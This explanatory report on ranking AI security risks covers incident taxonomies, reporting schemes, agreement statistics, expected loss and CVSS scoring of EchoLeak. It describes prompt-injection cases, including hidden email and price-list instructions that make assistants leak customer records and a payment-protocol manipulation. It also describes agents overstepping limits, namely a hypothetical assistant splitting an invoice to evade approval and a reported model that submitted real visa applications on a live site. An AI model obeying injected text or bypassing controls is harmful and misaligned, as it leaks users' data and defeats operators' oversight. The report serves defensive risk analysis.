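# Ranking AI security risks by severity: taxonomies, incident data and missing base rates

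## What is needed to rank AI security risks

An AI security risk is the chance and size of harm from an attack on an AI system, an attack carried out with AI, or a security breach that an AI agent commits without instruction. Organisations that build, use or regulate AI rank these risks to decide which ones get money and attention first. In ordinary cybersecurity, organisations set these priorities using a risk register, a list of threats with the likelihood and impact of each. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes such registers in its guidance on managing cyber risk. For AI, it is easy to list the threats but hard to estimate their likelihood and impact.

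A security team may have the budget for three new safeguards this year and a list of forty AI risks, including malicious emails, tampered training data, stolen models, phone calls to the finance department in cloned voices, and a coding agent that deletes a database. Each risk comes with a news story or a laboratory demonstration, but the team cannot tell which would disrupt work for an afternoon and which would close the company. Many organisations are in this position. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 66% of organisations expected AI to affect cybersecurity significantly within a year, while 37% had any process for evaluating the security of AI. They add that some people use "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from cyber threats, while others use it to mean the effects of advanced AI on national security,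 so two colleagues can disagree about a ranking simply because they have different lists in mind.

### The basic terms, with one assistant as the example

Suppose a wholesaler gives its staff an AI assistant with tools to read email, look up customer records, send email and pay invoices. Such an assistant is an AI agent, and *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains how one works. A program called the wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools. If the model needs a tool, it replies with the tool's name, and the wrapper runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The wrapper may not notify the user. This process repeats until the model has an answer. The tool results can include text from strangers, which then reaches the model in the middle of a task. Rescorla gives the example of an email that, when an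 agent summarises it, causes the agent to send the user's mail to an outsider.

The wholesaler's assistant reads strangers' emails and can send email. That combination is a *vulnerability*, a weakness that somebody could exploit, whether or not anyone has. In March, a stranger sends an email that tells the assistant, in white text on a white background, to forward the customer file, and the assistant sends 40 customers' records to an outside address. This is an *incident*, an event that happened. In April, another stranger tries the same trick, but the company's mail filter stops the outgoing message. This is a *near miss*, an event that could have become an incident but did not.

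The line between the last two is not clear. The US federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, reproduced in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), covers violations of security policy as well as an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes" information. Under that definition, what happened in April may well be an incident too, so one company could report two incidents where another, given the same facts, would report one.

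*Severity* is how bad the consequences are, and it can refer to actual or possible consequences. In March, 40 records were lost, but all 60,000 could have been lost because the assistant had access to them.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have occurred, and the *base rate* is the number of incidents divided by exposure. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant leaked data six times in 480,000 sessions in a year, or 1.25 leaks per 100,000 sessions. A sister company's assistant leaked only three times, but in 24,000 sessions, so its rate was ten times higher, at 12.5 per 100,000. The rate also depends on the unit of exposure. If the wholesaler's assistant opened 20,000 outside emails during those sessions and the sister company's opened 10,000, both leaked three times per 10,000 emails. The apparent difference in safety came from the sister company's assistant opening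 more outside emails per session.

### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and uninstructed actions

In an attack on AI, the AI system is the target. The white-on-white email is an example of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that the system combines with its operator's instructions. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the data a model learns from. In model theft, the attacker copies the model, either by breaking into the computers that store it or by working out its design or parameters from its answers.

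Security specialists sort the damage from such attacks by the property that the system loses. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see the information, and the March leak broke it. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay as they should be, and an attacker breaks it by getting the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice into the wrong account. Availability means that the system works when people need it, and an attacker breaks it by flooding the assistant with requests until staff cannot use it. NIST's (2025) glossary of attacks on machine learning has a version of all three for AI. It also includes "misuse enablement", which means getting around the owner's limits on a system's use and does not fit neatly into any of the three. The categories are still changing, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a draft new edition of the NIST taxonomy,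 is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

Misuse enablement shows how the choice of category can move a risk up or down a ranking. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, discuss people who trick a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb. Critics replied that the explanations were naive and impractical, so the harm was small. From a security point of view, the guardrail is itself worth protecting, and its failure counts whatever the chatbot then produces. Ranking by damage to the outside world puts this event near the bottom, while ranking by broken protections puts it much higher.

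Unlike attacks on AI systems, attacks with AI can harm a company whose own AI plays no part. For example, a fraudster uses a commercial chatbot to write invoices that look exactly like those of a wholesaler's suppliers, and an employee pays one. No repair to the wholesaler's own AI assistant would have prevented this. Exposure also differs, because it depends on how many criminals use chatbots and how often, which the wholesaler cannot count.

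The remaining kind of risk needs no attacker. Suppose staff ask the assistant to clear a backlog of invoices by Friday. Payments above $10,000 need a manager's approval, so the assistant, without being told to, splits a $30,000 invoice into four smaller payments. *Key Practices*, which NIST wrote with the NSA and CISA, calls a significant event of this sort an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's 2026 term. The definition covers significant uninstructed actions by agents that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action, so an action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed.

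This rule is clear on paper, but it makes classification depend on cause. Four odd payments look the same in the bank statement whether the assistant bypassed the approval rule on its own or followed hidden text in a supplier's email, so somebody has to go through the logs to find out. An event can also belong to two categories. If an agent breaks into another company's computers without being directed to, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the AI system as the source of a control incident and the other company's system as the target of a cybersecurity incident. Anyone counting incidents has to decide whether to count this as one or two.

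Not every official scheme separates the three kinds. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed two categories: AI under attack, and misuse or malfunction. The second category includes both a state's hacking campaign through chatbot accounts and a chatbot's made-up answers. NIST's notice of the workshop's findings, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), also groups misuse with malfunction and unintended actions. Two categories may be enough for deciding who should respond to an incident, but they work poorly for estimating base rates, because misuse grows with the number of people who want to do harm, while malfunction grows with the amount of work agents do.

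### Whether two people would file the same case in the same place

Inter-rater agreement is how often independent people, or models, give the same case the same label or score. The raw percentage can make a scheme look much more reliable than it is, because raters often agree by chance when most cases get the same label. Suppose two analysts sort 100 incident reports into "mild" and "severe", and each calls 10 of them severe. If they agree on 84 mild reports and 4 severe ones, their agreement is 88%. But if they had assigned the same numbers of labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 reports (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

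The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33. The analysts disagree mainly about the severe cases, which matter most to a team trying to identify the worst risks. Of the 16 reports that at least one analyst labelled severe, only 4 got that label from both.

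### Expected loss, and what five years of records leave out

Once labels are agreed, the simplest way to rank risks is by expected annual loss, which is how often an event happens in a year multiplied by its average cost. The expected losses from several risks can be added together. Soo Hoo's *How Much Is Enough?* traces the measure's use in computer security to a 1979 guideline from the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST. The measure never became an official standard, though many later models treated it as one. Judge Learned Hand used the same product in a 1947 American negligence case, where he compared the cost of a precaution with the probability of an injury times its gravity. Applied to budgeting, his comparison means that a safeguard is worth buying if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents.

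Now take two risks to the wholesaler.

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 100 times a year | once in 50 years |
| Average loss | $10,000 | $50 million |
| Expected annual loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cases expected in five years | 500 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no case in five years | practically zero | about 90% |

A and B have the same expected loss, so by that measure the wholesaler should pay up to $1 million a year to eliminate either. Soo Hoo objects that a single number cannot distinguish frequent small losses from rare enormous ones, although a company may tolerate the former and not survive the latter. FAIR Institute's *How Expected Loss Can Be a Misleading Estimate of Risk* gives lost laptops as an example of tolerable losses, since large companies lose them so predictably that they budget for it. If the wholesaler has $30 million in reserve, it can treat A as a running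 cost, but B would bankrupt it.

A team that estimates its risks by adding up five years of recorded losses and dividing by five will get A about right, at $1 million a year, but it cannot get the correct figure for B. If cases of B occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none in a period is e raised to minus the expected number. At one case per 50 years, the expected number in five years is 0.1, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.1), or about 0.90. In that case the team will estimate B at zero. Otherwise it will estimate at least $10 million a year, because one loss of $50 million is spread over only five years. Even after 50 years there is a 37% chance (e^(−1)) that B has never happened, and nobody will be running the same assistant by then.

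Soo Hoo faced a version of this problem when he tested his risk model on the public data of the time, which were largely anecdotal. The results supported only the cheapest additional safeguards. He called this conclusion very weak because many security experts thought the data understated both the extent and the cost of computer crime.

A constant rate is a generous assumption, and it suits accidents better than attacks. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault users would trigger by accident once in a million times may succeed every time for an attacker who controls the trigger. Attackers also change their methods as defenders respond, so last year's frequency of attacks partly reflects what attackers had thought of by then. The average loss can also be unreliable if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up a large part of the total.

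### Categories, counts, exposure and a severity scale

One company cannot learn the rate of B from its own history, but a thousand similar companies might if they combined their records. Over five years they would have 5,000 company-years of experience and should see about 100 cases. They would need four things to use that experience.

Ranking the risks requires categories, counts and exposure data. The categories must be clear enough that all thousand companies file the same kind of event under B, and kappa measures how well they agree. The counts depend on companies reporting their incidents, and Soo Hoo names the reluctance to share data as a major obstacle. Exposure data turns the counts into rates. A hundred reports of B from a thousand companies give a rate a hundred times higher than the same number from a hundred thousand, so the denominator must include companies with nothing to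 report. Exposure data also helps the wholesaler predict future incidents. If use of its assistant doubles next year and nothing else changes, it should expect twelve leaks instead of six.

Ranking AI security risks also requires a severity scale, because not every harm can be measured in dollars, and a leak of medical records has to be ranked against a fraudulent payment. As of October 2026, there was no settled official scale for uninstructed actions. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to establish severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, and they list incident severity scores as an area for future work.

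People who rank AI security risks start from different parts of this list. Some want to agree on categories first, while others score each weakness, ask experts, count incidents, or model attacks that nobody has yet recorded. They disagree about whether expert rankings match the incident record, whether scores and test results predict harm once a system is in use, whether severity should mean the harm an incident caused or the harm it could have caused, and whether researchers can infer anything about rare severe incidents from frequent mild ones.

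## The case for agreeing on categories first

People who want to settle the categories first argue that nobody can compare counts or scores until everyone files the same event under the same name. For example, a thousand companies like the wholesaler might have 100 cases in a year in which a document with hidden instructions makes an AI assistant leak data, and 70 in which a fraudster uses a cloned voice to get money out of the finance department. If the companies file 60 of the leaks as "prompt injection" and 40 as "data breach", but all the voice frauds under one name, their combined register ranks voice fraud first, although leaks were more common. More data would not help, because ten thousand companies would report 600 prompt injections, 400 data breaches and 700 voice frauds, and voice fraud would still rank first.

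Severity scores have the same problem. If companies tend to label a leak caused by prompt injection "data breach" when it is large and "prompt injection" when it is small, the average score for prompt injection leaves out the worst cases.

Standards bodies give similar reasons for their work. AI Standards Hub's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) describes ETSI's vocabulary of AI threats. ETSI, a European standards organisation, started the project because there was no common understanding of what counts as an attack on AI. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence* proposes an international standard on incident reports, arguing that laws are starting to require such reports and that consistent data needs a common framework.

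Even a well-documented event can be hard to count. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy did not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them. A register could count each application as an incident, count all 20 as one incident because they share a cause, or count none if it requires harm.

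### Where experts placed a common taxonomy

A taxonomy is a fixed set of categories with rules for deciding what belongs in each. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues, from the AI security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and other organisations, published an agenda that compares work on a taxonomy with other ways of improving AI security. They invited 30 experts to early interviews and spoke to five, which helped them draw up a list of 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They added ideas and rated the importance of each project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts in each area. The team combined the results as follows:

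cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A standard taxonomy ranked ninth on the published list of the most cost-effective priorities. It had the tenth-highest raw score, but moved up one place because auditing protocols, which scored second, appear on the list of the most important priorities instead.

The taxonomy project's ninth place depends heavily on how the team averaged the ratings. The team converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of its scoring guide, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The project's average importance was 15.2. That average and the published standard deviations fit ten ratings: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. The expert who gave the 5 therefore supplied 100 of the 152 points. If that expert had given a 4, the average would have been 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness about 0.21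 instead of 0.51, putting the project behind background checks for laboratory staff, which scored 0.48. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings and that small groups make the results sensitive to individual judgments.

The ranking is also weak support for agreeing on categories *first*. The experts ranked information and incident sharing above a taxonomy for cost-effectiveness. They ranked sharing second for importance, and the taxonomy did not make the top ten on that measure. They were rating projects rather than dangers, so a project could rank high because it was cheap.

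The agenda proposes six projects on terminology:

- a living glossary that gives competing definitions and common confusions
- workshops that bring together researchers from different communities
- large surveys of how people use the main terms
- a review of ambiguous terms in AI laws
- educational materials for policymakers and journalists
- tests of whether new definitions improve understanding

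These projects mostly deal with the names of whole fields and goals. "Alignment", for example, can mean that an AI system follows one user's wishes or that it respects the values of society. Clearing up such terms would help two colleagues discuss a budget, but it would not help them decide which category a leak belongs in. The comprehension tests come closest to what a register needs, although two people can understand a definition and still apply it differently to a difficult case.

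Another project in the agenda is more useful for ranking risks. Gekker and colleagues suggest a dataset of past cyber operations that records the same variables for each, including the attacker's capabilities, the target and the outcome. They note that incident reports, case studies and threat intelligence describe operations inconsistently, which makes them difficult to compare systematically.

### One poisoned document in five schemes

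Several widely used schemes already sort AI risks, but they sort different things. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning groups attacks by the attacker's goals and means. ATLAS, which the US non-profit MITRE maintains, arranges attack techniques by the stage of the attack they serve. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes top-ten lists of weaknesses, with separate lists for applications built on language models and for agents. Cisco's framework groups techniques by the attacker's objective. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them both by area of harm and by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

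Suppose a stranger poses as a supplier and sends a wholesaler a price list with an instruction hidden in the text. The company stores the list with its other documents. A week later, an employee asks the company's AI assistant to compare prices, and the assistant reads the list, follows the instruction and emails 40 customers' records to the stranger.

| Scheme | What it mainly sorts | Where the price list goes |
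|---|---|---|
| NIST (2025 edition) | Attacks, by goal and means | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques, by stage | Several entries, including prompt injection, poisoning of retrieved documents and the removal of data through the agent's tools |
| OWASP (2025 list for language-model applications) | Weaknesses | Prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency |
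| Cisco | Attackers' objectives, then techniques | Indirect prompt injection and data exfiltration |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Causes and areas of harm | Human, intentional and after deployment; privacy and security |

Each of these labels is reasonable and useful to somebody. A team that tests the assistant by attacking it can follow the steps in ATLAS. A developer can see from OWASP's "excessive agency" that the assistant should not have been able to email the customer file without approval. Someone measuring how much harm comes from deliberate misuse can use MIT's categories of causes.

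The labels become a problem when someone adds up reports from organisations that use different schemes. The leaked price list fits one main category in NIST's taxonomy and three in OWASP's list. If a register counts every OWASP label, it counts one leak three times. If it allows only one label per leak, two companies with the same leak may choose different labels.

The same word can also have different meanings. The assistant only read the price list and did not learn from it, so the attack was not data poisoning as NIST's glossary defines it. But ATLAS also uses "poisoning" for planting content in documents that a system will later retrieve. People could disagree even on MIT's simple question of whether a human or an AI was responsible, because the stranger wrote the instruction but the assistant sent the email.

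Some events fit one scheme but not another. If an AI assistant splits an invoice on its own to avoid an approval rule, there is no attacker, so the event falls outside NIST's taxonomy of attacks, but MIT's scheme covers it, with the AI as the cause. A ranking based on NIST's taxonomy would therefore leave out uninstructed actions, however often they happened.

### Separate records for weaknesses and incidents

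The five schemes describe kinds of risk, but a register also needs a form for recording individual events. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024) designed one in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* and have since revised it. They asked twelve experts in AI red teaming, the security industry, AI governance and market oversight what they would want in a reporting scheme. They then combined the answers with ideas from existing databases, research on AI security and the documentation that developers publish about their models.

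Their definition of an AI security incident has two conditions. An event must affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, and it must lead to at least one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or harm to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

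The wholesaler's leak in March seems to meet both conditions, since the assistant disclosed confidential records and probably broke data protection law by doing so. The attempt in April does not, because the mail filter stopped it before it did any harm. The 20 visa applications would not count either, as nobody reported any harm from them.

The definition does not mention an attacker, but the form includes a question about evidence of malicious intent, to confirm that the event is an AI security incident. If the assistant sends a customer's file to the wrong person by mistake, the event would count under the definition but not under the form's question about intent.

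Bieringer and colleagues use separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents. The vulnerability record describes the model, its intended use, the attack the weakness makes possible, and where the data, model weights and code came from. If the weakness came with a downloaded model, this information helps find other companies that use it. The incident record describes a particular event, including who had access, what security measures were in place, what harm resulted and whether other systems might be affected.

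Each vulnerability can be linked to several incidents, and each incident to several vulnerabilities. Suppose the wholesaler's assistant has two weaknesses. It obeys instructions hidden in documents (X), and it can email outsiders without approval (Y). Three incidents follow:

1. Hidden text makes the assistant quote a customer the wrong price. This needs only X.
2. Hidden text makes it email the customer file to a stranger. This needs both X and Y.
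3. A thief with an employee's password tells it to email the file. This needs only Y.

X and Y are each linked to two incidents, so adding up the incidents per weakness gives four, although only three happened. But the links also show that fixing either weakness would have prevented two of the three incidents, including the second. A register that allowed only one cause per incident would not show this.

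### How often three coders agreed

Bieringer and colleagues also tested whether different people would fill in the form in the same way. Three of them independently tagged five incidents from existing databases. Because the coders could write their own tags, the team measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which compares two sets of tags:

J = tags that both coders used / tags that at least one coder used

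The index is 1 if the sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose one coder tags the March leak "prompt injection", "confidentiality", "deployment" and "financial loss". Another uses the first three tags but replaces the last with "rights violation". They share three of the five tags used between them, so the index is 0.6.

Across the five incidents, the index ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, with a mean of 0.71. If two coders use the same number of tags, 0.71 means they share about 83% of them (2 × 0.71 / 1.71). Bieringer and colleagues consider this good agreement.

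The result is encouraging, but it rests on only five incidents. A sixth with an index of 0.3 would have lowered the mean to 0.64. Unlike Cohen's kappa, the Jaccard index does not correct for chance agreement, so tags that fit almost every case can raise it. The coders had also written the scheme themselves and had already discussed what its questions should mean. People at many different companies who had no part in that work would probably agree less.

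The coders disagreed most about harm. Bieringer and colleagues attribute this to two of the three coders having much less background in classifying harm than the third, and conclude that coders need guidelines. They may be right, but without agreement on harm, a company that can identify the most common attack cannot yet rank risks by severity.

Bieringer and colleagues also had ChatGPT fill in the form for cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents. Its agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, which means they would share roughly 71% of their tags if both used the same number of tags. The team recommends using language models only to support human coders. It does not say which version of ChatGPT it used, so the result is weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 could do.

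The scheme's scope is a bigger limitation. It excludes AI agents, systems with several models, and attacks carried out with AI. It therefore covers only one of the three kinds of AI security risk, attacks on AI systems, and only some of those. The wholesaler's assistant is an agent, so strictly speaking even the March leak is outside the current version. In early 2026 the team was collecting feedback from another 20 experts to extend the scheme to agents.

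### The ETSI standard

The abstract of *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* describes the taxonomy as the scientific basis of "an established industry standard". The rest of the paper says, more cautiously, that the proposal was chosen in late 2025 as the basis for an ETSI standard, and discusses what could follow if the taxonomy "gains acceptance".

ETSI divided its standard into three parts and published the first two in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) sets up a shared directory of reporting schemes and incident databases. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) defines a general form for incidents, based on a framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The form does not cite Bieringer and colleagues, and it has no dedicated field for the attack technique or the vulnerability.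 Their taxonomy would fit better in Part 3, which ETSI calls the "Security Container". In June 2026, the responsible committee's page, *TC SAI*, included Parts 1 and 2 in its short list of standards but not Part 3, so the part on security incidents had apparently not come out yet.

The published form would make some comparisons difficult. It requires a title, a description, a severity level and a type of harm, but the date of the incident and the name of the AI product are optional. Two people could therefore report the same event without the details needed to spot the duplicate. Many fields also accept free text, so companies can invent their own labels. The severity field mixes "hazards", which could plausibly lead to harm, with "incidents", which have led to harm, and it lists "incident" twice.

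Severity levels can have legal consequences. The EU's AI Act, which ETSI quotes in Part 1, normally gives providers of high-risk AI systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died and 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Two companies that classify the same event differently may therefore have different deadlines, or one may conclude that it does not have to report.

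ETSI originally planned a scoring system as well. In the 2025 slides *Polish presidency AI workshop*, Cadzow described the reporting standard "together with a Common Incident Scoring System", but none of the three parts has that title. An international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is also in development. NIST describes a working draft that turns the OECD framework into a "minimally sufficient" set of data elements for an incident report.

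### Whether fixed categories can last

One objection to agreeing on categories first is that AI changes faster than standards. Gekker and colleagues point out that early research on AI security dealt mainly with tricking or poisoning models built for narrow tasks, such as recognising images or detecting fraud. The field now also covers stolen model weights and agents that attack the computers they run on. The scheme by Bieringer and colleagues needed an extension for agents before the ETSI part on security had appeared.

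New categories can also create false trends. Suppose a register has 100 cases of prompt injection in one year and then adds a category for hijacked agents. The next year it has 70 cases of prompt injection and 60 of hijacked agents, all of which would have counted as prompt injection under the old rules. Prompt injection appears to have fallen by 30%, even though cases that fit the old definition rose by 30%. Keeping the old categories would avoid this, but readers couldn't tell how many cases involved hijacked agents. Gekker and colleagues warn that standardising terms too early can suppress useful differences in approach.

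Another objection is that no single scheme can serve every purpose. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, compares two failures of facial recognition. In one, a system does not recognise people with certain facial features as human. In the other, people change their features to get past a security camera. Preventing a repeat of the second failure depends on how easy the trick is, how many people know it, and whether other cameras share the same parts. Questions about an attacker would only add work to a report on the first failure.

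Security reports also need different rules about who may read them. Publishing a weakness helps defenders if attackers already know about it, but according to the post, the case for secrecy until the systems have been repaired is stronger if almost nobody does. ETSI takes a similar view in Part 1, where it describes a "basic bifurcation" between the information that the AI safety and AI security communities need.

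Supporters of common categories can reply that people can use different schemes if someone can translate between them. The OECD post suggests either adding security fields to the common framework or running a separate security process that remains compatible with it. ETSI's directory requires even less uniformity. Each entry must give the format version and a resource's type, name, address and contact details. The resource can be a database, a specification or another directory. This helps people find other schemes, but it does not show which labels in those schemes correspond to each other.

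Detailed labels translate well into broad ones, but not the reverse. If a company records that hidden text in a document made its assistant leak customer data, an analyst can file the event under NIST's "indirect prompt injection" or MIT's "privacy and security". But if a report is labeled only "privacy and security", the analyst can't tell whether the cause was hidden text in a document, a stolen password or an assistant's mistake, even with a table of equivalent categories.

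The thousand companies can use different taxonomies as long as they record the same basic facts, such as what the attacker did, which weaknesses made it possible and what harm followed. Harm is the hardest of these to standardise, judging by the three coders' disagreements. A table for translating between taxonomies also needs testing, because two analysts may match the same labels differently.

Counting can also begin before the categories are finished. Before the test with five incidents, two of the taxonomy's authors tried an earlier version on 16 incident descriptions. Using it on real cases revealed problems with the categories, and the team changed some of the questions, the sections and the wording of the explanations.

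## The case for scoring each weakness

EchoLeak was a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that searches a company's emails and documents. An attacker could email an employee hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could pull the email into its context, follow the instructions and leak private data, even if the employee had never opened the email. According to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the data at risk included chat histories and documents. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, and there was no evidence that any attacker had used it.

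Some people prefer to score weaknesses because a register of incidents would have no entry for EchoLeak. They argue that a defender has to act before harm occurs, when there are no incidents to count, and should therefore judge severity by how easily an attacker could use the weakness and how much damage that would do. Anyone can check the score if the formula is public.

Scoring each weakness is also quick. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who use the standard formula and found that the median time for an assessment was five minutes. A wholesaler could score a flaw in its assistant on the day of discovery, without waiting for many other companies to share their records.

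### The standard formula

The standard formula is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. It gives each weakness a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10 Critical. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* explains that the main score, called the Base Score, reflects characteristics of the weakness that stay constant over time and assumes the reasonable worst case across the different places where people run the software.

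In version 3.1, an evaluator rates eight metrics:

| Metric | Question | Answers and their weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where must the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network 0.85; adjacent network 0.62; local 0.55; physically present 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access does the attacker need first? | None 0.85; low 0.62; high 0.27 |
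| User Interaction (UI) | Must somebody else take part? | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |
| Confidentiality (C), Integrity (I), Availability (A) | How much of each does the victim lose? | High 0.56; low 0.22; none 0 |
| Scope (S) | Does the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component's own security boundary? | Unchanged or changed, which decides the version of the formula |

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, publishes the formula in NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. It has one part for exploitability and one for impact:

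Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Loss = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

If Scope is unchanged:

Impact = 6.42 × Loss

Base Score = Impact + Exploitability

If Scope is changed:

Impact = 7.52 × (Loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (Loss − 0.02)^15

Base Score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

The evaluator caps the result at 10 and rounds it up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero or less, the score is 0. A changed Scope also raises the weights for low and high privileges to 0.68 and 0.50.

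For example, NVD rated EchoLeak as exploitable over the network, with low attack complexity and no need for privileges or user interaction. It rated the loss of confidentiality as high, the loss of integrity and availability as none, and Scope as unchanged.

1. Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887
2. Loss = 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56
3. Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
4. Base Score = 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5 (High)

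*Understanding CVSS v3.1* explains that FIRST's committee sorted real vulnerabilities into severity groups, then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it matched those groups. The formula's constants therefore come from the committee's judgment rather than data on harm, and scoring extends that judgment to vulnerabilities the committee never saw. Wunder and colleagues cite a 2018 critique by Spring and others, who found no empirical or theoretical justification for the formula.

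### Two scores for EchoLeak

Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, as Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) records under the flaw's official identifier. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives 7.5 and names NVD as the source, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* lists the same score. Microsoft and NVD gave the same answers about how hard the attack was. But Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity and decided that Scope had changed. The formula shows how much each answer mattered:

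| | No loss of integrity | Low loss of integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The Scope answer depends on whether the leaked documents were inside Copilot's security boundary. Copilot had permission to read them, but other systems stored them, so either answer is reasonable. Supporters of scoring can point out that the public formula makes the disagreement easy to find. But a company that repairs Critical flaws first would treat this flaw differently depending on which rating it used.

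NVD and Microsoft both scored the attack as needing no user interaction, although the employee had to ask Copilot a question. In stored cross-site scripting, a similar case, an attacker plants code on a web page and the code runs when somebody visits. FIRST's guidance is to count that visit as user interaction. If asking Copilot a question counts too, NVD's score falls to 6.5 (Medium) and Microsoft's to 8.2 (High).

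The public records of EchoLeak are also inconsistent. Enginsight's *CVE-2025-32711* lists a score of 9.3 under both Microsoft and NIST, so NVD may have changed its rating or one of the listings may be wrong. The US cybersecurity agency CISA uses a separate scheme with labels instead of numbers. It labelled the technical impact "partial" on 11 June 2025, according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), but the label was "total" by 14 June, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

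### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in November 2023. This version removed Scope, and evaluators now rate the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. It also distinguishes passive user interaction, such as ordinary use of a product, from active interaction, and adds a metric for conditions the attack requires, for a total of eleven base metrics. For EchoLeak, an evaluator could now record the employee's question as passive interaction, but would still have to decide which system the documents belonged to.

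Version 4.0 also drops the short formula. It sorts the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups, which experts ranked by severity, and adjusts the score within each group. Users can then refine the score with Threat metrics, which cover whether attackers are using the weakness, and Environmental metrics, which describe the user's own systems. If users leave these blank, FIRST (2023) assumes the highest severity for both. Supplemental metrics add information without changing the score.

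### Attacks that work only sometimes

A conventional software flaw usually gives the same result every time, but a language model may follow a hidden instruction in one conversation and ignore it in the next. CVSS 3.1 has only two levels of Attack Complexity to express this. If an evaluator treats the model's unpredictability as a condition the attacker can't control, NVD's score for EchoLeak falls from 7.5 to 5.9, whether the attack works 60% of the time or 1%.

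An attack with a low success rate may still succeed if the attacker can keep trying. If each email has an independent 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 emails has a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If a filter blocks the sender after three attempts, the chance is only about 3%. The score would need to reflect both the success rate, which testers can measure, and the number of attempts.

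### The same injection in a chatbot and a payment agent

The consequences of an attack on an AI system also depend on what the system can do. Suppose a read-only chatbot answers employees' questions about suppliers' catalogues, and hidden text in a catalogue makes it quote the wrong price. The employee can check the price before ordering.

The same kind of text can also reach an agent that can make payments. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, studied this threat in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The protocol protects a payment authorisation only after someone has signed it, so a merchant can use the catalogue text and tool results that the agent reads beforehand to get a valid signature on a payment the user did not intend.

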